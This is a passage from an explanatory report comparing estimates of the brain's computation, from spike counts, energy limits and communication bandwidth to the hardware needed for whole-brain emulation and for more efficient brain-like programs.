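For his middle estimate, he guessed that matching people at classifying pictures would take 100 times the classifier's computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, because people recognise far more than its 1,000 categories and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. He also guessed that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has very roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results as low as 10^13 or as high as 3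 × 10^17. The high estimate multiplies the classifier's computation by 1,000, a number he says is basically arbitrary.

There is some evidence that the classifier and the cortex do related things. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained to classify images could predict about half of the explainable variation in spiking in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1). But the image accounted for more than 15% of the total variation in only about half of the neurons they recorded. In mice, V1 also carries signals about the animal's own movements. Carlsmith worries that asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. If so, even "surely at least a millionth" might not be a sensible answer.

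In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler made similar comparisons using language tasks. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech about as accurately as people do, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s. If transcription takes at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to at most about 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation takes 1% of the brain, the figure for the whole brain is about 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".

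The futurist Ray Kurzweil did the same with a program by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds. The program used 10^11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil assumed that its job takes up 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10^14. But in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as Grace quotes it, he used a figure 100 times higher, 10^16 calculations per second, for "functional emulation of human intelligence". That figure is therefore better read as a generous allowance than as a measurement. Kurzweil had a still higher figure for reproducing every synapse. According to Rathi's *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he multiplied 10^16 synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations each to get 10^19 calculations per second.

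The choice of task matters because the brain is much better at some tasks than others. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, but a chip can do it in one operation. If it took you five minutes and used a tenth of your brain, scaling up would give an estimate of one operation every 30 seconds for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers recognising objects a fairer test, since finding food and avoiding predators depended on it throughout our evolution.

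Another bias is harder to avoid because researchers can apply this method only to jobs that programs already do. The first jobs that programs learned to do well were probably among those that need the least computation, so Drexler's examples, which date from the 2010s, may underestimate the computation needed to match the brain. Carlsmith gives all these estimates less weight than counting spikes, though he takes the ones from the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

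### What the brain's energy could pay for

Landauer's principle, a physical limit, sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, which is one part of computing.

Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what was there. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy, roughly the number of ways a system's microscopic parts could be arranged, cannot fall. The reset reduces the number of possible arrangements inside the computer, so the computer has to release heat to increase the number outside. The minimum heat for each erased bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

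The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit

A watt is one joule per second, so the brain's 20 watts can pay for at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erased bits per second

This is easy to convert into FLOP/s for an ordinary chip. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, so a 20-watt computer at body temperature could do no more than about 10^21 such operations per second. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites a comparison of digital multipliers in which the most efficient design erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

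The brain may not work like an ordinary chip, though, and a computation does not have to erase information. An adder that outputs both the sum and one of the two inputs loses no information, because subtraction recovers the other input. In theory, engineers could build very long computations from steps like this, with few erasures. Landauer's principle alone therefore puts no limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

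To get a limit, Carlsmith must also assume that the brain's smallest useful operation uses at least as much energy as erasing a bit, and that one FLOP can replace that operation. If both assumptions are true, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

The claim about energy is well supported, because the brain's parts use far more energy than the physical minimum. A molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 *kT*, enough to erase 36 bits at Landauer's minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 *kT*. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful work as a computer does with one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so this would put the limit below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument depends only on how much energy cells waste, not on Landauer's principle.

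Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing information, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to this ideal. But he saw no evidence that biology uses anything like the approach engineers in his field are pursuing.

The same limit is far above what real chips achieve. NVIDIA's V100 uses 300 watts, enough to erase about 10^23 bits per second at room temperature, but it performs only 10^14 FLOP/s, a billion times fewer. If the brain got the same number of FLOP from each joule as a V100, its 20 watts would support only about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An estimate based on energy can therefore fall anywhere from 7 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and to narrow that range we would already need to know how much computation the brain does per joule.

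Another objection is that much of the brain's energy isn't used for computing. By one loose estimate, 40% goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. Spikes, which mostly carry signals from place to place, take another 17% of the energy in grey matter. Subtracting both from the 20 watts leaves about 9, which lowers the limit from 7 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21. The objection is correct but changes little, because the limit is still far above the other estimates.

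Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that even 10^20 is more than enough. The energy argument nearly rules out needing a simulation at 10^25 FLOP/s to match what the brain can do, but it doesn't help us choose between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

### How fast the brain moves information

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that the brain's communication is easier to measure than its computation, because spikes carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance signals. Communication also uses a large share of the brain's energy, at least 10% by AI Impacts' estimate.

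TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. To measure it, a supercomputer searches outwards from a starting point through a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points, synapses as the edges, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal:

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | TEPS |
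|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 × 10^14 | 0.1 | 0.18 × 10^14 |
| High | 3.2 × 10^14 | 2 | 6.4 × 10^14 |

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses eight supercomputers that had been measured in both TEPS and FLOP/s. The median machine had 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP for each edge it could follow. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Using the mean of 1.7 billion instead of the median makes almost no difference.

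This estimate is only partly independent of the spike count, because the TEPS figure is itself a count of spikes through synapses. The only new input is the 530 FLOP per spike, which comes from supercomputers and contains no information about brains. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

The 530 may not even be a good guide to computers in general. It may partly reflect competition among makers at the time for places on a ranking of supercomputers by 64-bit arithmetic. John Gustafson of Intel, whom AI Impacts quotes, said that makers had sped up this arithmetic so much that it had become almost irrelevant for predicting performance across the full range of applications.

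The ratio of arithmetic to data movement can vary widely even within one chip. For each byte it reads from memory, an H100 can do about 20 operations in plain FP32 and about 590 in FP8 using its matrix units. Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles more, if either.

The ratio of computing speed to memory also changes over time. Moravec noticed in 1998 that computers had usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction they performed per second. His retina calculation gave 10^14 instructions per second for the brain, which fitted this pattern if each of its 10^14 synapses stored one byte. He took the match as support for his figure, though he knew of exceptions such as video processors. The V100, which descends from graphics hardware, performs about 3,000 operations per second for each byte of memory. At that ratio, a brain with 10^14 bytes of memory would perform 3 × 10^17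 FLOP/s.

A comparison based on bandwidth gives a much lower figure. Christiano estimated that each spike carries about 10 bits, which would mean the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. Both rates are higher than the brain's, so a natural guess is that the brain's computation is also no greater than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. That is at least 100 times lower than the estimate from supercomputers. Carlsmith had not checked Christiano's numbers and gives neither result much weight.

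Limited communication doesn't guarantee limited computation, either. RSA-240, a number used to test code-breaking methods, is only about 800 bits long, but finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time. A neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, more than enough to specify a problem that hard, though neurons almost certainly don't factor large numbers.

The communication method offers one decent argument against very high figures. If the brain could perform 10^20 FLOP/s but moved as little data as Christiano estimates, much of its computing power would probably be wasted. Evolution could then have produced a better brain by using less energy and space for computation and more for wiring.

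### Why published estimates run from 10^12 to 10^28

AI Impacts reports that published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The range is this wide mostly because the estimates answer different questions, rather than because of uncertainty about one quantity.

Drexler's figure of under 10^15 is for doing the brain's tasks by any method that works. The conversion from TEPS gives the arithmetic speed of a typical supercomputer that moves as many signals as the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^18 for simulating the brain's spikes, 10^22 for simulating its electrical activity in more detail, and 10^25 for simulating its chemistry. AI Impacts has not reviewed all the estimates it lists, and says some don't look credible.

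Averaging these estimates would therefore be a mistake. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10^20 FLOP/s. A computer that fast would be at least 100,000 times more powerful than Drexler thinks the brain's tasks require, but 100,000 times too slow for Sandberg and Bostrom's simulation of the brain's chemistry. The midpoint also depends on which questions people happened to ask. If someone published an estimate for simulating every atom, the midpoint would rise even though nobody had learned anything new about how people think.

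The most relevant estimates for a brain-like AI are of the computing power needed to reproduce what the brain does. Excluding those based on networks that predict the retina's spikes, they range from about 10^12 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, similar to the range from counting spikes. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but most of these methods depend on a guess that could change the answer by a factor of 100 or more.

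| Method | Result, FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, detecting edges and movement (Moravec) | 10^12 to 10^15, depending on the scaling ratio | Omits other jobs the retina does |
| Retina, predicting spikes (Carlsmith) | 10^16 to 10^20 | The networks may be far larger than necessary |
| Visual cortex, classifying images (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Nobody knows what share of the cortex a classifier replaces |
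| Speech and translation (Drexler) | 10^12 to 10^13; concludes under 10^15 | Uses jobs that programs may find unusually easy |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10^14; he adopted 10^16 | Rests on one program and a guess at its share of the brain |
| Energy limit (Carlsmith) | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Too loose to separate the plausible figures |
| Communication, supercomputer ratio (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Assumes brains share a ratio found in eight machines |
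| Communication, compared with a V100 (Carlsmith) | At most 10^14 | Assumes the brain balances computing and communication as a GPU does |

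## How much computation would a biologically detailed brain simulation need?

Simulating the brain's cells takes far more computation than doing the same job more directly, but it might work even if nobody understands how the brain thinks.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the first systematic estimate in their 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They didn't know how much biological detail a simulation would need, so they made a separate estimate for each level of detail.

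### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels

The roadmap has 11 levels. Level 1 describes the mind as a set of functions, like ordinary software, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions inside molecules. For levels 3 to 10, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things to track by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. The table shows five of these levels.

| Level | What the program tracks | Number | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s | Memory |
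|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 TB |
| 4, spiking network | Each spike and the state of each synapse | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 TB |
| 5, electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents along each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 TB |
| 6, metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1 million TB |
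| 10, single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 TB |

Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 short pieces, called compartments, and calculates the voltage in each. This needs much more computation than level 4 but little more memory. Level 6 uses ten times as many compartments and adds about 100 chemicals in each, which multiplies both the computation and the memory.

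Some of the published totals don't equal the product of their factors. The level 4 factors multiply to 10^19, not the published 10^18, although 10^18 would be correct for 10^14 synapses, which is closer to modern counts. For level 5, the roadmap lists 1,000 FLOP per compartment per *millisecond*, but the total uses 1,000 FLOP per update, with ten updates per millisecond. Using the rate as labelled, the total would be 10^21.

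An appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a model much like level 5, in which each of 10^15 compartments runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at 1,200 FLOP. But 1,200 FLOP covers only one millisecond of simulated time, so a full second takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. It therefore seems safer to put level 4 at 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s and level 5 at 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s.

An early simulation gives a similar figure. In 2006, researchers used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses. The machine had a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. That is about 6 million FLOP of capacity per synapse for each simulated second. At the same efficiency, a brain with 170 trillion synapses would need about 10^21 FLOP/s to run at human speed. This figure measures the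 computing capacity the program occupied rather than the arithmetic its equations required.

The right level depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the exact currents in the computer's transistors, because small variations in current don't change the ones and zeros. A simulation of a turbulent fluid can't safely leave out small eddies, because they can alter large ones. Emulation is practical only if the brain, like the computer, has some level below which the details stop mattering.

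Nobody has found which level of detail is enough. At a workshop held for the roadmap, an informal poll favoured levels 4 to 6, which span a factor of ten million in computation. Two participants thought simpler models might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. The poll is weak evidence about the brain, but the last suggestion is sensible, because the first working emulation would probably include many details that later experiments showed to be unnecessary.

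The roadmap also lists the estimate at the top of the range that AI Impacts reports, 10^28 FLOP/s, which comes from a 2006 work by Jack Tuszynski. That estimate is so high because it treats the proteins in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help a cell keep its shape, as bits that switch every few nanoseconds. Anyone who thinks that the brain computes with spikes and synapses can disregard it.

### Two reference models from 2025

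Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) revisited the hardware question in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They still couldn't say how much biological detail a simulation needs, so they estimated the computation for two specific models.

The simpler one uses *leaky integrate-and-fire* neurons. Each neuron has one changing quantity, its voltage *V*, which follows the equation

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

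Here *I* is the incoming current, *E* is the resting voltage, *g* measures how quickly charge leaks out, and *C* is how much charge the membrane holds per volt. Incoming current pushes the voltage up and the leak pulls it back towards rest. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets the voltage. Each arriving spike produces a current that rises and fades in a fixed pattern.

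The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each, which is probably enough to capture some of the computation in dendrites. Its synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, in which each synapse has a store of transmitter that spikes use up and that refills over time. The program also tracks how much of the store the next spike will release and how much current is still flowing in the receiving cell. A synapse can therefore grow weaker or stronger for a few seconds after heavy use.

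For a human brain, the online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The data behind the complex model show where the computation goes. The program updates everything every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second:

170 trillion synapses × 8 FLOP × 10,000 updates = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

86 billion neurons × 345 FLOP × 10,000 updates = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

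Synapses account for 98% of the total. Updating one is cheap, but there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

The simpler model could need far less. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, or 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The computation needed for synapses depends on how the program handles them. Even one FLOP per synapse at every update would add 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But if all synapses of one type produce currents of the same shape, the program can keep one running total of those currents per neuron and update it only when a spike arrives at a synapse. At one spike per second and two FLOP per spike, the synapses would add only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

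A simple spiking model of the whole brain might therefore need only about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 times less than the complex one. This is also the amount that Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough to match human performance. But the spiking-model estimate assumes that neurons are as simple as the equation above, and neuroscientists disagree about whether they are.

Neither model can form lasting memories, because neither includes long-term changes in synaptic strength. A person simulated this way might follow a sentence but could not learn a colleague's name. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating a typical human includes the full human capacity to learn, as does any reasonable standard for human-equivalent work. The published 10^19 FLOP/s therefore omits some of the computation a working copy would need, even if the neurons it assumes are detailed enough.

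Both models also leave out glia and neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed neuron models could need hundreds of compartments, so the more complex model isn't an upper limit.

The hardware required depends on which of a chip's speeds applies. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human brain with Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100s, and credit it with over 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The cluster reaches that speed only with matrix units, which can't be used for the small, separate updates that make up most of the complex model. Without matrix units, it does about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, slightly less than the model needs. At 32-bit precision, the model would need about 210,000 H100s running at full speed.

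Moving the data would be even harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means reading 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the simulation would need about 8 million H100s.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Most of these updates are wasted, because a synapse that receives about one spike per second has no new input in 9,999 of every 10,000 updates.

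An *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This works because the synapse's variables follow predictable exponential curves between spikes, so the program can calculate their current values directly from the time elapsed, without computing the values in between.

Each calculation takes roughly 100 FLOP, which covers three exponentials at about 25 FLOP each, delivering the spike and looking up its target. Each of the small updates it replaces takes only 8 FLOP, but the program would have to do 10,000 of them a second. It does the larger calculation just once a second, so the synapses need about 800 times less computation.

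Neurons are harder to speed up than synapses. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron's voltage changes continuously and doesn't follow a simple curve, so the program has to update it every tenth of a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom expected little benefit from event-driven simulation for a related reason. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets an input every tenth of a millisecond on average, so there are no quiet periods to skip. This is a good argument about neurons, but it doesn't apply to individual synapses, which are idle nearly all the time.

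| | Updating every synapse each step, FLOP/s | Updating synapses only on spikes, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Neurons | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^17 |

The total falls by a factor of about 44, and the neurons now account for nearly all of it. Tripling the firing rate to three spikes per second would raise the total only to 3.5 × 10^17. Reducing the total further would require a simpler neuron model.

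Long-term learning could raise the total again. A rule that adjusts a synapse only when spikes arrive might need another 100 FLOP per spike, which is too little to matter. But some models of learning depend on the calcium level inside each synapse, which keeps changing between spikes. Updating that level with 10 FLOP per synapse would add 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if done every 10 milliseconds, or 1.7 × 10^18 if done every millisecond. An event-driven simulation that can learn would therefore plausibly need about 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, though the lower half of that range requires a learning rule that uses fairly little computation.

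Delivering 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s would take about 4,800 H100s at their ordinary 32-bit speed. But that many chips wouldn't have enough memory for the simulation, because the program has to store each synapse's state all the time, even though it may use the synapse only once a second.

| What the program stores for each synapse | Bytes | Total for 170 trillion synapses | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
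| Three 32-bit variables and the target's address | 16 | 2.7 PB | 34,000 |
| The same with 16-bit variables | 10 | 1.7 PB | 21,000 |
| 32-bit variables, with learning | 32 | 5.4 PB | 68,000 |
| 16-bit variables, with learning | 18 | 3.1 PB | 38,000 |

The rows with learning assume that learning doubles the 32-bit storage. Using 16-bit numbers for learning is risky because they can't represent a change smaller than about one part in 2,000. If learning consists of many tiny changes, the program may round them all away. Keeping only the learning variables at 32 bits would require 26 bytes per synapse, or about 55,000 H100s.

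Many synapses are weak, and deleting the weakest would reduce the number of chips needed. Deleting half of all synapses would cut the 38,000 H100s to 19,000, and deleting three-quarters would cut them to just under 10,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work properly after either deletion. A range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s is reasonable for an emulation that learns, but only if all storage is 16-bit and, at the lower end, most synapses are deleted.

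Memory bandwidth could still be a problem. Reading and rewriting a synapse moves about 64 bytes, because a GPU fetches memory in blocks. At an average of one spike per second per neuron, this comes to 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second, which about 3,300 H100s could handle at full bandwidth. But a neuron's synapses are scattered across memory, so a GPU might reach only 10 to 30% of its full bandwidth, which would raise the number of chips to between 11,000 and 33,000. At three spikes per second, bandwidth could become a tighter limit than memory capacity.

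Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven methods to save a lot of computation, but note that few GPU programs for brain simulation support them well. Specialised chips have used these methods for years. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built from such chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these machines to match the brain's number of neurons and about 1,300 to match its number of synapses.

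### Simulations that researchers have run

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as the human brain, though with simpler neurons, fewer synapses or both. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulation and lists earlier ones, including the first three in this table.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
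| Kunkel and colleagues | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 2,482 seconds |
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 388 seconds |
| Igarashi and colleagues | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes of the K computer | 322 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB each | 65 to 119 seconds |

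Izhikevich's 2005 simulation had about 10^15 synapses, more than any of these, but it regenerated them instead of storing them and took 50 days to simulate one second on 27 processors.

The Lu team's simulation, which they published again in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and updated them every millisecond. Simulating one second took 120 seconds when the neurons fired 30 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 spikes per second, and 65 at 7. The commonly cited speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies only to the 30-spike case. A straight line through these points suggests that it would still take about 50 seconds at one spike per second. Most of the time evidently went on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

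Arithmetic speed didn't limit the simulation. Together the GPUs could perform 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP in 65 seconds. Even if each neuron needed 100 FLOP per millisecond, updating them all would have taken only about 9 × 10^15 FLOP, and delivering the spikes would have added perhaps a tenth as much. About 99.9% of the available arithmetic would have gone unused. While adding up incoming spikes, each GPU performed only 2 to 5 billion FLOP/s out of a possible 9 trillion, because the data it needed was scattered across its memory.

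Communication between chips also slowed the simulation. When the researchers tested a smaller network, it ran much faster with each block of brain tissue connected only to two neighbouring blocks than with realistic wiring. Their paper *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a partial remedy. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and routing messages between groups of GPUs more carefully cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half.

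Simulations with simpler wiring can already keep up with real time. In 2019, a Japanese supercomputer took 0.78 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a cat-sized model of the cerebellum with a billion neurons. The cerebellum has a very regular structure, so this doesn't show that a whole-brain simulation could run as fast.

The 2023 simulation's memory requirements are more encouraging. Its GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 170 trillion synapses would fit in 0.8 petabytes, or about 10,000 H100s, without any pruning. But the simulation's synapses had fixed strengths, so the program didn't need to store variables for learning or short-term changes.

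*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on the 2024 paper, notes that the paper's simulation included roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 FLOP/s. It concludes that today's largest computers are about the right size to model every synapse. This is fair if the model can run slower than real time, but not if it has to run at human speed. At the same efficiency, simulating 170 trillion synapses in real time would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s of hardware. This estimate assumes that adding chips would keep making the simulation faster, which gets harder as the chips spend more of their time exchanging messages.

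The same scaling suggests that 10,000 to 40,000 H100s might have enough memory to hold an emulation but still not run it at human speed. Lu and colleagues' GPUs had as much memory as 2,800 H100s and as much memory bandwidth as 4,200. Their simulation used much simpler neurons and a time step ten times longer, but it still ran 65 times slower than real time.

Wang and Aimone also expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses. The event-driven estimate already has this pattern. A program can skip idle synapses fairly easily, but it's much harder to skip dendrites that have their own continuous activity.

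According to Futurism, a technology news site, a German team working with Markus Diesmann showed in late 2025 that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a spiking network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is twice as many synapses as in Lu and colleagues' model, though the network leaves out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. The team was still preparing the full simulation, so its speed can't yet be compared with that of Lu and colleagues' model.

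None of this work has tested whether a simulated brain can think. Lu and colleagues compared their model with brain scans of a person doing a visual task and found a correlation of over 0.65. But they had adjusted the model to follow the scans, and each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. A model can match those averages without making the decisions a person makes during the task.

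The simulation's wiring is a stronger reason to doubt that it could think. The researchers used scans to estimate how strongly each 3-millimetre block of the brain connects to the others, then chose the individual connections between neurons at random. A person's memories and skills depend largely on which neurons connect and how strongly, so random connections would contain none of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues call such human-scale simulations feasibility tests. By their definition, even a minimal emulation must have different types of neurons and an accurate map of individual synapses. The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain.

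## Could a program match human thinking with less computation than the brain uses?

A program that did the brain's work without copying its cells could leave out most of the detail in an emulation. Some people therefore expect such a program to need far less than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s estimated by counting spikes through synapses. Others expect it to need more, at least for a long time.

### The brain as an upper bound

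The argument that a program could need less computation than the brain starts from the fact that the brain can do human-level thinking. If X FLOP/s is enough to reproduce everything the brain's cells contribute to that thinking, then at least one program that thinks at a human level can run on X FLOP/s. The most efficient such program therefore needs X FLOP/s or less.

This limit applies to the best program, which may be very different from the first one written. People who don't know the brain's algorithms could write worse ones that need much more than X. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the limit as agreed and describes two opposite views on how close programmers will get to it.

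On one view, programs will become far more efficient than the brain. Evolution never selected people for writing code or inventing technology, so the brain is probably not very good at using its resources for either. On the other view, programs will stay far less efficient for a long time, because evolution has tuned the brain over millions of lifetimes and programmers would have to rediscover all of that tuning.

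Byrnes mostly rejects the second view. He accepts that the brain's wiring and settings involve some tuning, but thinks a small team could find good enough values by trial and error. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he adds that the design has to fit in the fairly small human genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Humans went on to develop farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

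The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design can be. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the design is to find, since a short answer can take a very long search. Byrnes makes this point when he explains why nobody has found the brain's algorithm yet. His example in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. An AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026, so people working with AI may soon solve problems that people alone have long failed to solve.

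He also has only limited sympathy for the first view. When people propose a cleverer way to organise intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does it or does something better. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the computation. He thinks it matters more how well the brain's algorithms suit a chip. Signals travel much faster in a chip than along nerves, and he thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerves. If he is right, a program could do without the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses.

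### How much the calculator and the console justify

Byrnes's largest saving is a factor of 100, which he supports with the example of a laptop simulating a pocket calculator. Suppose the calculator has 5,000 transistors and takes 1,000 clock ticks to multiply two numbers. A simulation that uses one operation per transistor per tick needs 5 million operations, while the laptop could multiply the numbers directly with one.

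The Super Nintendo example gives a smaller ratio. The near-perfect emulator needed a PC with roughly 120 times the clock speed of the PCs that had run less exact emulators. That happens to be close to Byrnes's 100, but clock speed is a rough measure because newer processors do more per clock cycle. Even the less exact emulators needed about eight times the console's clock speed, and none of them ran a game with less computation than the original machine.

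Byrnes also mentions DICE, a program that simulates every transistor in some of the earliest video games. In 2011, the fastest computer available couldn't run DICE's simulation of the 1972 game *Pong* in real time.

How much computation can be saved in these examples depends on how much detail the simulation includes, and Byrnes's estimate for the brain includes very little. He counts one FLOP for each spike through a synapse, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating the brain's ion currents, the closest equivalent to simulating a calculator's transistors, would take 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s, at least ten million times more. To divide his estimate by another 100, he needs a reason to think that spikes are also low-level detail, like the switching of single transistors.

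A program might be able to match human thinking with less computation than the brain uses. Much of the cortex consists of narrow columns of about 100 neurons, called minicolumns. If each column does one job, a programmer who understood that job could write it as a single unit. Similarly, if the brain represents an object by a pattern of active neurons among several thousand, a program could use a serial number instead. Such simplifications could easily reduce the computation by a factor of 100, or by much more, but nobody knows what a minicolumn does. If the neurons in a column do mostly different things, replacing them with a single unit could save almost no computation.

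The factor of 100 therefore remains a guess, and Byrnes's argument supports 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s better than 10^11 to 10^12. His conclusion about gaming PCs doesn't depend on the lower range, because the RTX 4090 roughly matches his upper bound of 10^14 even without its matrix units.

### Guesses far below the brain

Yudkowsky's guess of a 1995 home computer is much lower than any estimate Byrnes defends. The guess is about what people might achieve after a hundred years of work, or perhaps a thousand. Yudkowsky also thought a superintelligence could probably fit a human-speed mind onto a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Byrnes quotes both remarks but knows of no written argument for either.

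One objection to the 286 is that it couldn't process what a person sees. Each second of 640 by 480 video at 30 frames per second contains about 9 million pixels. A 286 ran at around 10 million clock ticks per second and needed several ticks for most instructions, so it couldn't do even one operation on every pixel. This rules out human-like vision, but a machine that worked only with text would avoid the problem.

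The need for memory is harder to avoid. The 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for human-level work with so little stored knowledge. Programs can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but the 286 is probably too slow for that to help enough. A typical home computer in 1995 also had no more than 16 megabytes of fast memory, although its hard disk could hold hundreds of megabytes.

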